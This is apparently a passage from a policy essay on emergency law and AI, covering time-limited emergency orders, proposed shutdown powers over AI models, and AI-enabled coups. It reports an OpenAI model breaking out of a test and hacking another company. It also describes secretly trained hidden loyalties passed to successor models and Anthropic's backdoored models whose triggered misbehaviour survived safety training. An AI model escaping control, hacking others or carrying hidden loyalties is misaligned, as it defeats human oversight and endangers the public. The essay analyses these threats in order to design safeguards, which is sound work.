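A strict emergency law achieves little if ministers can take the same measures under a looser one. Legislators could prevent this by attaching the time limits to the measures themselves. Any order that closes businesses, confines people to their homes or skips a required consultation would then expire after 30 days unless legislators voted to extend it, whichever law the minister had used.

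### When nobody can say that the emergency has begun

Both laws assume an event with a beginning and an end. Reason's *The Lockdown Showdown* (2022) argues that an emergency is by definition a discrete, time-limited crisis, and that the pandemic strained this idea. A gradual AI crisis would strain it much more.

Suppose a benefits office's backlog grows by a few per cent a month. To use emergency powers under Britain's law, ministers would have to show a threat of serious damage to human welfare and that ordinary legislation would take too long. Neither would be true in the first month. By the twentieth month the damage might be serious enough, but ministers would have had plenty of time to pass an ordinary law. If they used the act anyway, they would have to make new regulations every 30 days for years, since people won't stop using chatbots. Under the American law, a president could declare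 an emergency in any of those months and renew it every year, and there would be no clear date when it ought to end.

Ackerman's plan would work better here than it first appears to. In a slow, disputed crisis, an extension of emergency rule would probably not get 80 votes out of 100, so emergency rule would end after about six months. By then the legislature would have had time to hire caseworkers, simplify the benefit or change the tax system, which it should do through ordinary law.

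Emergency powers would still be useful for sudden events within a slow crisis. If the cloud service that pays pensions failed, ministers might need to let banks pay customers last month's amount without checking it. Such a power can have a measurable start and end. It could begin when payments to 100,000 people are two days late and end when 99% of payments have gone out on time for two weeks, or after 30 days, whichever comes first. These numbers are illustrative, and an agency would choose its own from its records.

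Expiry also has to cover whatever officials collect or build while they have the power. Singapore's government told people that it would use data from its COVID-19 app only to trace contacts. In January 2021 it admitted that the police could use the data in criminal investigations, and parliament then passed a law limiting this to serious crimes. Software may be even harder to withdraw than data because, as Peterson notes, rebuilding a service is expensive. A law that lets an agency automate its decisions in an emergency should therefore require the agency to keep the staff who did the work before, and to switch the system off on the expiry date unless legislators approve the system itself.

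### Emergency powers over AI

American politicians proposed several new emergency powers over AI in 2026, but Congress had passed none of them by early December. In July, days after an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked another company, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, such as a loss of control. Roll Call reports that ignoring an order would cost up to $20 million a day. A month of defiance would cost up to $600 million, which the largest AI companies could afford and might choose to pay if they thought they were about to overtake a rival.

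In November, California's government proposed giving the state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successor (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). A proposed California ballot measure would also have created a commission able to issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office.

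On 2 December, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor, but this had no legal effect because only the president can declare one (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). His bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence has been in committee since September, and he plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats take control of Congress.

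The European Union has a comparable power that does not require an emergency. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to use its ordinary enforcement powers to require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose AI model, and the company can challenge the decision in court.

*Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on the trade blog Bureau of AI, criticises the American proposals for being vague about what would trigger the powers. California's plan refers to "an emergency", and the outline of the federal SAFE AI Act, which three House members published on 19 November, refers to a "serious and immediate danger". Whoever held the power would have to decide under pressure what evidence was enough. The post also warns that a shutdown order is of little use if nobody has tested whether the company can carry it out.

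Precise triggers can fail because a company could stay just below a fixed threshold, or because the next dangerous behaviour may not be listed. A reasonable compromise is to let officials act on their own judgment for a few days but require firm evidence to continue. For example, an order suspending a model could lapse after seven days unless a judge with access to the company's confidential records found that the danger persisted. The company would know when the suspension was due to end, and officials would have to start gathering evidence at once.

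Shutting down an AI model can also cause an emergency. In June, all users of Anthropic's two models lost access at once, whether or not they posed any risk. If a welfare agency had built its claims system on one of the models, its work would have stopped too. Officials with the power to shut down a model should keep a list of the essential functions that depend on it, and the agencies that run those functions need a fallback before anyone uses the power.

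### If the people who could refuse are machines

A legal limit on emergency power works only if someone obeys the law when a leader does not. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back, and one commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag members out and that he had not obeyed. That gave 190 of the 300 members time to get inside, where they voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

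Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove a check on leaders who seize power. Such leaders have always needed many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse, delay or warn others. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and officials, and obeyed whoever was in charge, a leader could do without that cooperation. The paper also describes two other dangers. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve one person's interests, and the model might pass that loyalty on to the models it helps to build. Or a small group could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

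Proposed safeguards against an AI-enabled coup are of three main kinds. First, governments and developers should require AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, even if the head of state orders it. Second, several bodies should oversee military and government AI, and more than one company should supply it, so that no single person controls enough of it to take over. Third, independent auditors should check models for hidden loyalties, using information about how the company trained them.

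A system that follows the law needs a way to know what the law is when institutions disagree about it. In South Korea, the declaration of martial law and the vote against it came less than three hours apart. The German decree of 1933 was formally valid, so a law-abiding system might have enforced it. If a system can refuse its commander's orders, an enemy could send it forged evidence that a lawful order is illegal. One way to limit both problems is to have the system refer a doubtful order to a named judge or legislative officer, and neither obey the order nor act against the commander in the meantime, though in a war people could die because of the delay.

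Having several overseers would also slow down honest decisions, and an armed force supplied by many companies is harder to run. Audits can't yet offer much certainty. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when they saw a hidden trigger, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could easily miss the behaviour.

Another objection is that people aren't a very reliable check either, as Robodebt showed. A model that refused every clearly unlawful order might protect citizens better than frightened officials. That is a reason to build refusal into government AI early, while enough people still work alongside it to notice when it fails.

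A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* at the online forum LessWrong warned that a human coup would make it easier for AI to take power. Someone who seized power with AI's help would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to check it. This could deter a careful plotter, though perhaps not a reckless one.

Nobody has yet carried out a coup with AI, so there is no direct evidence for the argument or for the safeguards, but governments can test part of the argument. Before an AI system takes over work that used to need many officials, testers could give it unlawful orders, such as to investigate a list of journalists or to ignore a vote ending an emergency, and report to an opposition-led committee how many it carried out. They should repeat the test after each update and each change of government, since either could change whose orders the system follows.
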